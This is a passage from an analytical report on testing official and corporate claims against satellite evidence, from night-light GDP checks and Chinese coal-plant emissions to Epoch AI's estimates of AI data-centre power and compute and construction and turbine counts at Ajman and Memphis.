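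Martinez's sample ends in 2013, when the older data stopped being produced. Regan and co-authors (2025) have since compiled a series for 1992 to 2023 that corrects for saturation, for light that spills into neighbouring pixels and for the change of satellites. In low-income settings, the corrected series predicts local development better than the uncorrected data, particularly over time, so it would allow a stricter test of Martinez's finding.

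Ho Fai Chan and co-authors used night lights to examine democracies alone and found that overstated growth preceded gains in the incumbent's popularity. If democracies exaggerate too, Martinez's estimate measures only how much more autocracies exaggerate. Martinez's finding also doesn't apply to every autocracy. *China's GDP Growth May be Understated* (Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, 2018) used night lights to weight Chinese economic indicators, and its results were consistent with growth above the official rate.

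Official figures can also change a great deal without any evidence of deceit. Goes, a political scientist at Colorado State University, found that between 2005 and 2020 the World Bank published four different values for Equatorial Guinea's growth in 2000, ranging from 1.47 to 18.2 percent. Night lights could not have shown which was right, because nearly all the light from Equatorial Guinea comes from oil companies burning off gas. Henderson and colleagues left the country out of their analysis for that reason.

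An automated replication, *Martinez (2022)*, translated the study's code into another programming language and obtained 0.0216 for the key coefficient, compared with the published 0.022. This confirms the arithmetic but not the interpretation. The evidence that autocracies exaggerate their growth on average is fairly strong, because the pattern appears where governments have a motive and an opportunity to exaggerate. The size of the exaggeration is much less certain, and the result cannot establish that any particular government exaggerated.

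Comparing cities within one country avoids many of the differences between national economies. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) ranks Chinese cities by reported GDP and by brightness. A city that comes 10th in reported GDP but 25th in brightness ranks 15 places higher than its lights suggest. This may mean that its officials inflated the figure, although a city of banks and software firms could show the same gap without any lying. The gaps tended to be smaller where social media accounts published articles with specific economic data, while articles about GDP without such data showed no similar pattern. This fits the idea that officials exaggerate less when others can check their numbers.

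### Chinese coal plants under a tighter standard

*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) applied the motive-based test to individual facilities. China required coal plants to meet new limits on sulphur dioxide, a harmful gas formed when sulphur in the coal burns, by 1 July 2014. The limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre of exhaust gas in most of the country, and to 50 in "key regions", which are heavily polluted and populous. Plants in key regions therefore had far more to gain from false readings. Penalties for falsifying data had also historically been lower than those for breaking the standard.

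The declared figures came from instruments in the plants' chimneys, which upload hourly readings to public websites. Karplus and colleagues collected these readings for 256 plants in Guangdong, Hubei, Shandong and Shanghai from November 2013 to July 2016. For an outside measure, they used NASA's Ozone Monitoring Instrument, which records the total sulphur dioxide in the column of air below the satellite. They averaged its readings within 35 kilometres of each plant.

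A circle that size usually contains several plants. For the comparison, the researchers kept only 35 relatively isolated ones, each with at least half of the coal-power capacity in its circle. They then estimated how much each measure changed at the deadline:

Sulphur dioxide = α × (1 after the deadline, 0 before) + plant-and-year effect + calendar-month effect + controls + error

The coefficient α is the change at the deadline. The plant-and-year effect gives each plant its own baseline each year, and the month effect removes the usual seasonal pattern. For the satellite data, the controls include wind, rain, temperature and missing readings. Karplus and colleagues ran the regression once on the logarithm of the plants' readings and once on the logarithm of the satellite readings.

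The results below are in log points, which are close to percentages when changes are small. The largest fall in the table, 53.6 log points, is about 41 percent.

| Change at the deadline | Plants' own readings | Satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Other regions, all isolated plants | −32.5 | −20.8 |
| Other regions, large isolated plants | −29.3 | −22.7 |
| Key regions, all isolated plants | −50.9 | +0.4 |
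| Key regions, large isolated plants | −53.6 | +1.6 |

Outside the key regions, both measures fell. The satellite measure should fall less because it also picks up gas from other sources. If a plant emits 60 percent of the sulphur dioxide in the circle around it and cuts its emissions by 30 percent, the total falls by only 18 percent. When Karplus and colleagues kept only plants with at least 70 percent of the local capacity, the two measures fell by almost the same amount, 26.8 and 27.0 log points. This is good evidence that the satellite can track real changes at single plants.

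In key regions, the plants reported a larger fall and the satellite detected none. Karplus and colleagues concluded that falsification was plausible there, and gaps in the data gave a further sign of it. Plants sometimes stopped providing readings for a few weeks, reporting that their pollution controls were not working properly. After the deadline, plants in key regions reported much better compliance when the readings resumed than before the gap. Elsewhere, the readings before and after the gaps were similar.

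They also tested several innocent explanations. Leaving out the winter months, when heating boilers run, did not change the result. Other factories near the plants showed no significant rise in emissions that could have masked a fall. But the researchers couldn't rule out that plants had moved production to boilers without monitors. In that case every published reading could be accurate even though the plant as a whole emitted as much as before.

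The key-region result seems to depend on only about seven plants, since key regions provided just 190 of the 901 monthly observations from the 35 isolated plants. The fall of 50.9 log points that the key-region plants reported has a standard error of 23.9. If the satellite readings had tracked the plants' readings as closely as they did elsewhere, they should have fallen by about 33 log points. The observed result differs from that by a little under two standard errors, if the errors in the two measures are independent. This suggests misreporting but does not prove it.

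The result is compatible with cleaner air in key regions. Because each plant has a separate baseline for each year, the estimate depends on what changed within 2014. Without the adjustments, the average satellite reading around plants in key regions was 19 percent lower after the deadline than before. Nationally, *India Is Overtaking China as the World's Largest Emitter* estimates from satellite data that pollution controls eventually eliminated about 80 percent of the sulphur dioxide that China's coal would otherwise have produced. Many plants also reported their own violations. After the limit tightened in key regions, the plants' reported readings met it in only about half of all hours, so falsification was far from universal.

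A similar comparison in Europe shows why the motive matters. *Evolution of SO2 and NOx Emissions from Several Large Combustion Plants* compares reported emissions with data from the same satellite instrument for 2005 to 2015. At two Polish plants and one Spanish plant, reported emissions fell clearly while the satellite data showed no trend. The study attributes such differences to other sources of pollution and to the time of day the satellite passes. Treating every mismatch as fraud would have meant accusing these plants too. The Chinese evidence is stronger because the mismatch appeared where the limit was tightest but not where it was looser.

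The Chinese case is the closest of these precedents for checking AI data centres. Individual power plants at known locations published readings from their own instruments, and a satellite independently measured something closely tied to those readings. Karplus and colleagues suggested using such comparisons to alert officials to major cases of manipulation. Inspectors would then use the satellite data to decide where to look, but they would still have to find the proof themselves.

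### Could the test work for AI developers?

The test needs many reporting parties, because satellite estimates of any one of them are noisy. Suppose the satellite estimate for each company is typically off by 30 percent in either direction. With 72 companies that have a strong motive to exaggerate and 72 that do not, a researcher could detect an average exaggeration of about 10 percent. With five in each group, only an average exaggeration of nearly 40 percent or more would be detectable. Only a handful of developers train the largest AI models, and most of them face similar pressures, so it would be hard to find even five for the comparison group.

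Researchers could compare sites instead of companies, since Epoch AI's database already lists 99 sites. This would help less than having 99 independent sites, because a company that operates a dozen data centres could decide at headquarters how all of them report. Twelve false reports that follow one instruction count statistically as little more than one. Coal plants, by contrast, have their own managers, who may make different choices about honesty.

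The test also requires knowing whether a developer has a motive to overstate or understate its figures. A developer that wants to impress investors has reason to overstate its computing capacity, while one that wants to stay below a legal threshold, such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP, has reason to understate its training compute. A company may have both motives at once, but the test could still work for one type of declaration at a time, especially around the date when a new rule takes effect, as in China. Regulators could also compare what a developer tells them with what it tells its shareholders.

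The hardest condition to meet is a stable proxy, an observable quantity whose relation to the declared one stays the same across reporters and over time. A satellite can measure the sulphur dioxide that a power plant emits, but training compute has no comparable emission. A data centre with its own gas turbines produces pollution that a satellite may detect, but one that buys electricity from the grid can train a model without producing a plume. Even exact power readings would not be a stable proxy for computing, because new chips do more work per watt. If developers with a strong motive to understate also bought the newest chips first, those chips would raise their declared computing relative to their power use and could hide the understatement.

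## Epoch AI's estimates of data-centre power and computing capacity

Epoch AI has made the most developed public attempt to estimate AI computing capacity from satellite images. It estimates a data centre's power from its cooling equipment, then uses that figure to estimate the number of chips and their computing capacity. The result depends heavily on identifying the chips correctly, but the images don't show which chips are installed.

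Cooling is a sensible place to start because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that the building has to remove. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, calls cooling "a very useful clue for figuring out the power consumption" in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

### Finding and recognising a site

Epoch AI's analysts usually learn about a site from company announcements, news stories, social media posts or commercial databases before they find it in images. For example, they learned about Amazon data centres in Mississippi from the *New York Times*. They then searched images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings on it because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. The analysts also find sites by accident. While looking for part of a Meta data centre in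 New Albany, Ohio, they found Amazon and Microsoft data centres.

From above, the main hall of a data centre looks much like a warehouse or factory. Epoch AI tells them apart by a combination of three features:

- Cooling equipment: rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof.
- Backup generators: rectangular units in a row beside the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
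- A substation: in the United States, usually a grey slab with boxes and cables on top. In China, a building often covers the substation, but the cables coming out of it are still visible.

The Federation of American Scientists says that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse. It doubts that analysts could find even the largest data centres in images without knowing roughly where to look, because the buildings may look too ordinary.

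AI data centres need so much outdoor equipment because their chips sit close together. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips is just over 2 metres tall but uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in an ordinary data centre. Air can't carry that much heat away, so liquid flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it out of the room.

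Data centres commonly release the heat outdoors in one of two ways. In a cooling tower, some of the water evaporates and cools the rest. An air-cooled chiller blows outside air over coils of refrigerant and evaporates no water. Both have fans on top, but a fan on a cooling tower typically removes far more heat, so an analyst who confuses the two will badly misestimate the data centre's power.

Small sites are much harder to recognise. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a 10-megawatt facility, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building stands out. But a 1-megawatt facility can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel. Koopmanschap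 and Barten cite an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, but the similarity in cooling equipment is a good reason to expect small sites to be missed.

### From fans to megawatts

After identifying the type of cooling, the analysts count the units and, where it matters, the fans on each one. They also measure the fans' diameter and each unit's footprint. At the site in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle equips for OpenAI, they saw rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each and concluded that these were air-cooled chillers.

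Epoch AI estimates each unit's cooling capacity with a regression, a formula fitted to the published specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It has one model for chillers, based on the number of fans, and another for cooling towers. Two more formulas convert cooling into power:

- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

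Epoch AI includes a cooling overhead because lighting and power supplies also give off heat that the cooling equipment has to remove. Unless it has better evidence, it assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. It bases these values on industry figures such as an average PUE of 1.44 for data centres of at least 30 megawatts and Google's average of 1.09 in 2025. Choosing 1.4 instead of 1.2 raises the estimate of total power from the same image by 17 percent.

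The largest uncertainty is in the cooling capacity. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be between half and twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs it. In an earlier version of its method, quoted by 404 Media, Epoch AI attributed this range to fan speed.

### The cooling towers in Omaha

Epoch AI illustrates its cooling model with a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, and checks the result against a state permit. A close-up shows one building with seven cooling towers, each with two large fans. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which Epoch AI says almost exactly matches the 144,480 gallons of water a minute in the permit.

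The conversion from gallons to megawatts uses two industry standards. A flow of 3 gallons a minute corresponds to one "cooling tower ton", and each ton removes 4,396 watts of heat:

- 144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons
- 48,160 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 megawatts

However, the draft permit from the Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy (2025) gives 144,480 gallons a minute as the total for 14 towers in two buildings. Each tower has two cells, and each cell handles 5,160 gallons a minute. Seven towers would therefore handle 72,240 gallons a minute, equivalent to about 106 megawatts.

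Either the 210.5 megawatts covers both buildings and Epoch AI's caption mentions only half of the towers, or the model's estimate for one building is twice the true figure. The first explanation is much more likely, because Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives each building 79 megawatts of IT power, which fits 106 megawatts of cooling but not 210.5. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)*, on a similar Google site in Iowa, also reports seven towers on a building and an average of 79 megawatts per building. If the model's figure covers 14 towers, it is within 1 percent of the permit. But anyone who applied the caption literally to another seven-tower building would estimate twice that building's actual power.

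Even with the right number of towers, the cooling capacity is 33 percent higher than the IT power, which seems too much for lighting and power supplies to explain. The likely reason is that a chiller's compressor also adds heat. To allow for this, engineers count a cooling tower ton as 15,000 British thermal units an hour, a quarter more than an ordinary ton of cooling. After allowing for the compressors' heat, the towers can remove about 169 megawatts from the two buildings. This is 7 percent more than the buildings' combined IT power of 158 megawatts, which is a plausible overhead.

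### From megawatts to chips

Epoch AI then works out which chips a building contains. Companies sometimes disclose this. When they don't, Epoch AI infers it from who owns the chips, when the building opened, and its separate estimates of which companies bought which chips. It assumes that chips come into use about three months after they are sold. For a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia B200s, and for a Google building that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mixture of two generations of Google's TPUs.

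The formulas are then:

- Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)
- H100-equivalents = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

Server overhead covers the other parts of an AI server, such as memory and ordinary processors. IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the remaining computing equipment in the building. For chips other than Nvidia's, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74, taken from the specifications of an Nvidia server with 72 B200 chips. The last formula divides by the speed of an H100. Epoch AI halves the speed given in Nvidia's data sheet, because that figure applies only to calculations that can skip many of the zeros.

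Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the IT power of one building at Abilene at 103 megawatts. Nvidia rates the B200 chips in the building's servers at up to 1,200 watts each, and each chip performs about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IT power per chip | 1.2 kilowatts × 1.74 | 2.09 kilowatts |
| Number of chips | 103,000 kilowatts ÷ 2.09 | about 49,300 |
| Computing speed | 49,300 × 5 × 10^15 | 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s |
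| H100-equivalents | 2.5 × 10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) | about 125,000 |

Epoch AI's own figures are about 50,000 chips and 127,000 H100-equivalents. The calculation comes close to these because the type of chip is known. When Epoch AI also knows the number of chips, it can work backwards to IT power, and it trusts that result more than an estimate based on cooling.

Without knowing the chip, the same power could mean very different amounts of computing. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site's IT power to rise from 237 megawatts to 395 by the third quarter of 2028, an increase of two-thirds. It expects computing capacity to rise from 199,000 H100-equivalents to 904,000, or four and a half times as much. Every building has the same IT power, so the difference comes from the chips:

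| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (forecast) | 79 | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (forecast) | 79 | 401,000 |

The fifth building would have ten times the computing capacity of the first. In May 2026 the land for Buildings 4 and 5 was still empty, so their figures are a forecast about Google's future chips and construction plans. The images support this forecast only by showing that Google has cleared enough land.

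Estimates for finished buildings can also change while the images stay the same. An earlier version of Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimated the computing capacity of the first two buildings at 108,000 H100-equivalents. The September 2026 version lowers that estimate by 19 percent, to 88,000, but leaves IT power unchanged at 158 megawatts.

Computing capacity per watt can differ even more between some sites than between New Carlisle and Abilene. Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)* lists 368 megawatts of IT power and 637,000 H100-equivalents, while *Google New Albany* lists 339 megawatts and only 207,000. Pryor has 9 percent more power but about three times the computing capacity. That difference is much bigger than the cooling model's usual error.

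### How accurate are the power estimates?

Epoch AI has obtained the actual cooling capacity in only two cases, and the model's estimates were almost exactly right in both. In other cases, it compared the model's output with a reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. The outputs were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference values.

These results probably overstate the model's accuracy. Epoch AI says that the largest error was higher at first and that it then tuned the model, partly on the reference data. If that data included the Omaha permit, the tuning could explain some of the near-perfect match. Some of the reference values are also estimates, because converting a chip count into IT power requires assumptions about overheads.

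Epoch AI is more cautious about its accuracy in general, expecting only 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. All the reference cases were within that limit, since an output at 77 percent of a reference value is off by a factor of 1.3. A stricter test would be to fix the model, apply it to new sites and only then look at their permits.

With this margin, only large misstatements would be noticeable. If Epoch AI estimates a site at 200 megawatts, its 80 percent range is about 143 to 280 megawatts, so a declared figure of either 150 or 270 could be true.

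Epoch AI has more evidence for Abilene than for most sites. It has six estimates of the total power of each building there, from sources that include direct reports of capacity and its own cooling and chip models. The estimates range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. The highest is 37 percent above the lowest, which is good agreement for such different kinds of evidence. However, all eight buildings share a design, so any error in the figure for one applies to all of them. For the whole site, the estimates range from 1.1 to 1.5 gigawatts.

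### Cooling equipment that misleads or cannot be seen

The worst error Epoch AI reports was at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Its analysts mistook the units beside one building for evaporative cooling towers, so their model produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. They realised this was unrealistic for a building of that size and later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which evaporate no water. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now lists the building's IT power as 369 megawatts, about a quarter of the mistaken figure.

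The size of the fans helps explain the mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* reports that Fairwater cools its hot water with 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 metres) across, slightly larger than the 5.5-metre fans in Omaha. Each fan cell in Omaha removes about 7.6 megawatts of heat, according to the permit's figures. If all 172 Fairwater fans serve the first building and each removed as much heat as one in Omaha, they would remove 1.3 gigawatts in total, or about 1.6 after allowing for their larger area, which is close to Epoch AI's result. The current estimate implies only about 2.1 megawatts of IT power per fan.

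A planning figure could have seemed to confirm the error. MISO, the regional grid operator, was planning for 1,480 megawatts of Microsoft demand in 2026 in Mount Pleasant, the town where Fairwater stands. That is close to the mistaken figure, but it covers everything Microsoft planned there, not one building. Epoch AI avoided the mistake by considering the building's footprint. Floor area can rule out an impossible power estimate, but it is too rough a guide to produce a good one because racks differ so much in how much power they use.

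Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover standard Amazon buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside. One data centre of this type can still hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. The gap is serious because Amazon is one of the largest owners of AI data centres. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as racks use more power.

For these buildings, an analyst can try to estimate power capacity from the backup generators instead. The plans for one Amazon site used by the AI developer Anthropic list 238 diesel generators. These would be easy to count from above, but their power rating would have to come from the permit. Backup capacity is often designed to cover a site's peak demand, but Epoch AI warns that it is sometimes much lower, increasingly so at the largest sites.

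### When a finished building starts work

Satellite images date construction well, but they show less reliably when the chips start to run. In an image from 24 March 2026, Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene looked complete, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside Buildings 1 and 2. Almost a month later, Oracle said that 200 megawatts were operating, which matched only Buildings 1 and 2. Epoch AI therefore dated the start of Buildings 3 and 4 to late May. Counting every building that looked finished in the March image would have put the site's IT power at 412 megawatts instead of 206.

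Moving fans are better evidence. At Google's Pryor site, a drone photographed spinning fans in September 2026. For a Meta site in Utah, Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* reports coloured marks on many of the fans in a satellite image. The marks appear because the sensor records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade is in a different place in each colour. They show that the cooling is running, but not how much power the site is drawing.

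Comparing Epoch AI's early forecasts with later events is another test of how well it interprets construction activity. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the first phase of Fairwater to start in March 2026, and Microsoft announced that it was operational on 16 April. Epoch AI expected Abilene to reach 1 gigawatt of total power in July 2026, but by its current estimates the site passed that level around the beginning of November, about four months late. It also expected all of Fairwater to be running by September 2027, a forecast that relied partly on old permit applications. Images from May 2026 showed that Microsoft had regraded the land for a new design with nine more buildings, which Epoch AI now expects in 2028.

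### How much of the world's AI computing the database covers

The database opened in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States, which held about 15 percent of the AI computing capacity that chip companies had delivered worldwide. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. The database could therefore be missing between 21 and 70 percent of the world's AI computing capacity.

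The interval is so wide partly because the images cannot show how much capacity Epoch AI has missed. Epoch AI derives the world total from its estimates of chip sales, and it also has to estimate the capacity of the sites it knows, so both parts of the fraction are uncertain.

Much of the missing capacity may be at sites that Epoch AI has not examined. It gives priority to the largest sites, generally leaves out those that opened before 2024, and includes a planned site only once construction has started. It accepts smaller sites outside the United States to make the list more balanced, but most of the listed sites are still American. Data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of computing capacity.

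The database's growing coverage can mislead in the same way as the improved forest map did in Europe. Someone who compared the database's totals from November 2025 and a year later would count newly discovered sites as newly built ones. The dated timeline for each site avoids most of this problem, because a site that Epoch AI adds late still appears with its real opening date.

### Images, permits and company statements

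An estimate can check a company's declaration only if it does not depend on what the company said. Epoch AI combines images with permits and company statements because this makes the estimates more accurate, but it also makes them less useful as an outside check. The table separates the evidence:

| Quantity | What images show | What other evidence adds |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Buildings, cooling units, generators and substation | News, announcements and permits that narrow the search |
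| Construction | Dates of clearing, roofing and installation | Planned dates and later phases |
| Cooling capacity | Type, number and size of most outdoor units | Manufacturers' specifications, and sometimes a permit |
| IT and total power | Only what follows from the cooling equipment | Assumed overheads, permits and company statements |
| Chip type and number | Occasional indirect clues | Chip sales and company statements |
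| Owner and user | Sometimes a familiar building design | Permits and company statements |

Only the middle column is fully independent of the owner. Manufacturers' specifications come from third parties, but the permits and chip numbers that Epoch AI used to tune its cooling model came largely from owners.

In September 2026 an Oracle executive said that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings at Abilene, with 618 megawatts. This is exactly six times 103 megawatts, Epoch AI's figure for each building. But Crusoe, the site's developer, had already reported 103 megawatts per building, so the match mostly shows that two companies in the same project gave consistent numbers. Satellite images provide a less precise but more independent check. They confirm that the buildings exist and have cooling equipment, and the cooling model's estimate of total power per building is between 139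 and 190 megawatts. That range includes the 150 megawatts per building implied by Crusoe's plan for 1.2 gigawatts across the site.

As evidence, permits fall between images and press releases, because the owner supplies the information but gives it to a regulator who needs it for another purpose, such as limiting pollution from diesel generators or cooling towers. A company that exaggerated its cooling equipment to impress investors would also be declaring more pollution. However, permits describe plans as well as finished buildings, and plans change. Permits can also be hard to connect to a site. The Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy proposed to issue the Omaha permit to Westwood Solutions LLC, so a search for Google's name could miss it.

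Company statements can be ambiguous even when true. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 chips, so a claim of 50,000 GB200s could mean 50,000 AI chips or 100,000. Epoch AI says people in the industry usually mean the smaller number, and it checks other sources to be sure.

Epoch AI says its database labels each chip type and chip count as either a company disclosure or an estimate. The database also shows how confident Epoch AI is about each site's owner and user. In a version with 96 sites, 86 had a named owner and 71 a named user. Readers have to go through the spreadsheet of calculations linked for each site to find out how much of its power figure came from images.

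### Heim and Pilz's objections

Of the three things Heim and Pilz thought were hard to determine from images, Epoch AI has made the most progress on power. When its analysts identify the cooling equipment correctly, they can usually estimate a site's power capacity to within a factor of 1.4, which is enough to distinguish a 100-megawatt site from a 300-megawatt one. This capacity is an upper limit on the power the site uses.

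The objection about chip type remains strong, although Epoch AI has found one case where the outside of a building gave a clue. At Abilene, some later buildings have the same design as the first two but slightly larger chillers, which suggested the same number of servers, each using more power. This fitted Nvidia's B300, a newer chip whose sales were growing at the time. The clue was useful only because Epoch AI already knew the owner, the supplier and the chips in the earlier buildings. The evidence is also mixed, since Oracle's later figure still works out at 103 megawatts for every building.

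The number of chips is even harder to estimate, because Epoch AI usually calculates it by dividing the estimated power by the power of the assumed chip. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using images from early in construction instead, when the foundations may show how many rows of racks the hall will hold. An analyst would still need to know what goes into each rack, and would need an image from the short period before the roof goes on.

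When Epoch AI launched the database, it wrote that it could estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". That fairly describes its power estimates at well-documented sites, but not its computing estimates where the owner has not disclosed the chips. If Google had filled Omaha's third building with the same chips as the second, the building would look the same from above but add 48,000 H100-equivalents instead of 111,000.

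## Ajman and Memphis: two data centres compared with their owners' statements

Epoch AI uses companies' statements to improve its estimates, whereas the Federation of American Scientists used images to test such statements at two sites. At Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, it compared a builder's announcements with the progress of construction. At the Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, it compared the number of gas turbines on the site with the number the local authorities allowed. The first comparison also depends on what a press release meant by "complete", and the second on what a permit covered.

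### Khazna's announcements about Ajman

Khazna, a data-centre company owned by the Emirati technology group G42, announced the Ajman project in October 2024. The announcement, carried by the utility EtihadWE, describes a 100,000-square-metre facility with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each, or 100 megawatts in total. Khazna then had 360 megawatts of capacity, according to Cabral (2024), so Ajman would increase that by more than a quarter.

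According to the announcement, Khazna had already broken ground, would finish in 15 months, and would have the data centre operating by the third quarter of 2025. The last two are hard to reconcile, since 15 months from October 2024 is January 2026. Khazna may have planned to open some halls before it finished the others.

On 21 April 2025, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete and that the "initial project phase" would be finished in December 2026. The trade publications Gulf Construction and MEED repeated this statement, so their reports do not independently confirm it.

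| Khazna's claim | Images |
|---|---|
| Ground broken by mid-October 2024 | 14 October 2024: site perimeter and a dark line of disturbed ground |
| Steel structures complete by 21 April 2025 | 3 April 2025: foundations unfinished. 22 August 2025: no steel yet at the eastern end |
| Operating by the third quarter of 2025 | 22 August 2025: frame unfinished. 13 November 2025: roof well advanced |

The images supported the claim about breaking ground, but it was easy to satisfy because the phrase has no exact definition. The October Sentinel-2 image, with its 10-metre pixels, was detailed enough to show the disturbed ground, and a sharper image from November showed that the dark line was the beginning of a paved road. Some work had started by 3 May 2024, five months before Khazna announced anything. An image from that day shows storage units and two fenced construction yards.

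The claim about the steel is more doubtful. The Federation of American Scientists relies mainly on the image from 3 April, which shows large stretches of bare ground where the eastern part of the building would stand. But Khazna made its statement 18 days later, and builders could have done some of the work in that time. The later images are better evidence, because any steel standing at the eastern end in April would still have been there in August. In late May and June, builders were still laying pale slabs, probably concrete, over the foundations. On 22 August, the foundations at the eastern end were still exposed, with no steel on them.

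Khazna may have meant only the steel for the first phase, since the design was modular and Jain's *Khazna QAJ1 Ajman Data Center Project* gives that phase as only 30 of the 100 megawatts. It may also have meant steel that had been made in a factory but not yet put up. The images cannot rule out either reading, but they show that construction was at least four months behind what the statement would ordinarily mean.

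The original opening date was unrealistic. According to the Federation of American Scientists, data centres usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Counted from October 2024, that would put the opening between April 2026 and April 2027, a range that includes Khazna's revised date of December 2026. Khazna gave the new date in the same statement in which it declared the steel complete, so a careful reader could have noticed the delay without satellite images.

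### Ajman in late 2026

The Ajman data centre appears not to have opened by early December 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on 18 November, describes it as more than a year late and now due in December. Even if Khazna meets that date, it may open only the first phase. Jain's figure of 30 megawatts for that phase comes from a market-research profile, so it needs confirmation.

In February 2026, Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, announced an award for Ajman in a press release, *Khazna Awarded Uptime Tier III Certification of Design Documents*. The award covers the plans and is the first step in the certification process, so it does not show that the building was finished. Uptime Institute issues a separate certificate for constructed facilities, and 22 of Khazna's 30 data centres had one.

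Ajman's delay also affects forecasts for a much larger site, the Stargate UAE campus in Abu Dhabi, which Epoch AI expects to reach 1,000 megawatts of IT power in early 2028. To estimate when the first 200 megawatts would be ready, Epoch AI compared the campus's first two buildings with Ajman. In November 2025 the two buildings looked three to six months behind Ajman but were progressing faster, so Epoch AI expected them and Ajman to be ready in December 2026. That forecast depends partly on Khazna's own revised date for Ajman, and Epoch AI's latest sharp image of the Abu Dhabi site, from 16 November 2025, is more than a year old.

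### Counting turbines in Memphis

In June 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI, began turning a former factory in Memphis into the Colossus data centre. It installed gas turbines to generate electricity on site.

Turbines are fairly easy to recognise from above. The Federation of American Scientists looks for cylindrical exhaust stacks, which appear as circles, beside square air-intake filters. The turbines stand in rows and all face the same way. Backup diesel generators are smaller and look like plain containers.

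| Date | Turbines at Colossus | Type of evidence | Turbines with an air permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2024 | At least 16 | Campaigners' letter | 0 |
| 31 March 2025 | 35 | Photograph from an aircraft | 0 |
| 1 July 2025 | At least 24 | Satellite image | 0 (15 from the next day) |
| 19 October 2025 | 12 | Satellite image | 15 |

The Federation of American Scientists reports instead that the company was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, and therefore treats the 35 seen in spring 2025 as a clear violation. This conflicts with The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (August 2024), in which the Shelby County Health Department said that the turbines had no air permit and did not need one. *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025) also reports that none of the turbines had a permit until July 2025.

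The number 15 comes from an application that the company made on 3 January 2025 and the county granted on 2 July. These dates are in a letter to Musk from Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The letter wrongly places the growth to 35 turbines between June 2025 and March 2026. The aerial photograph shows that all 35 were there by the end of March 2025.

The company held no permits at the time, so the dispute was about whether the law required them, which a photograph could not settle. If the company had held permits for 15 turbines, a photograph of 35 would have shown that 20 lacked permits. Fortune (2025) reports that officials relied on an exemption allowing the turbines to run for up to 364 days without a permit. Patrick Anderson, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, replied that no such exemption exists for turbines and that more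 than 364 days had passed anyway. The company maintained that it was complying with the law.

The count of 35 came from an aircraft that flew over the site for the law centre. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a satellite image could have served the same purpose. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) reports that a later satellite image, from 1 July, showed at least 24 turbines. The county approved 15 the next day.

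The October image shows 12 turbines, which is within the permit's limit. The Federation of American Scientists concludes from the image that the company was keeping to its permit and had responded to complaints. But the permit also caps emissions, according to Hoodline's *Memphis Health Department Approves xAI's Gas Turbine Project Amid Environmental Concerns* (2025), and compliance with that cap can't be checked by counting turbines. The permit expires on 2 January 2027. The law centre appealed against it in July 2025 on behalf of two groups, including the civil rights organisation NAACP (2025).

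### The turbines at Southaven

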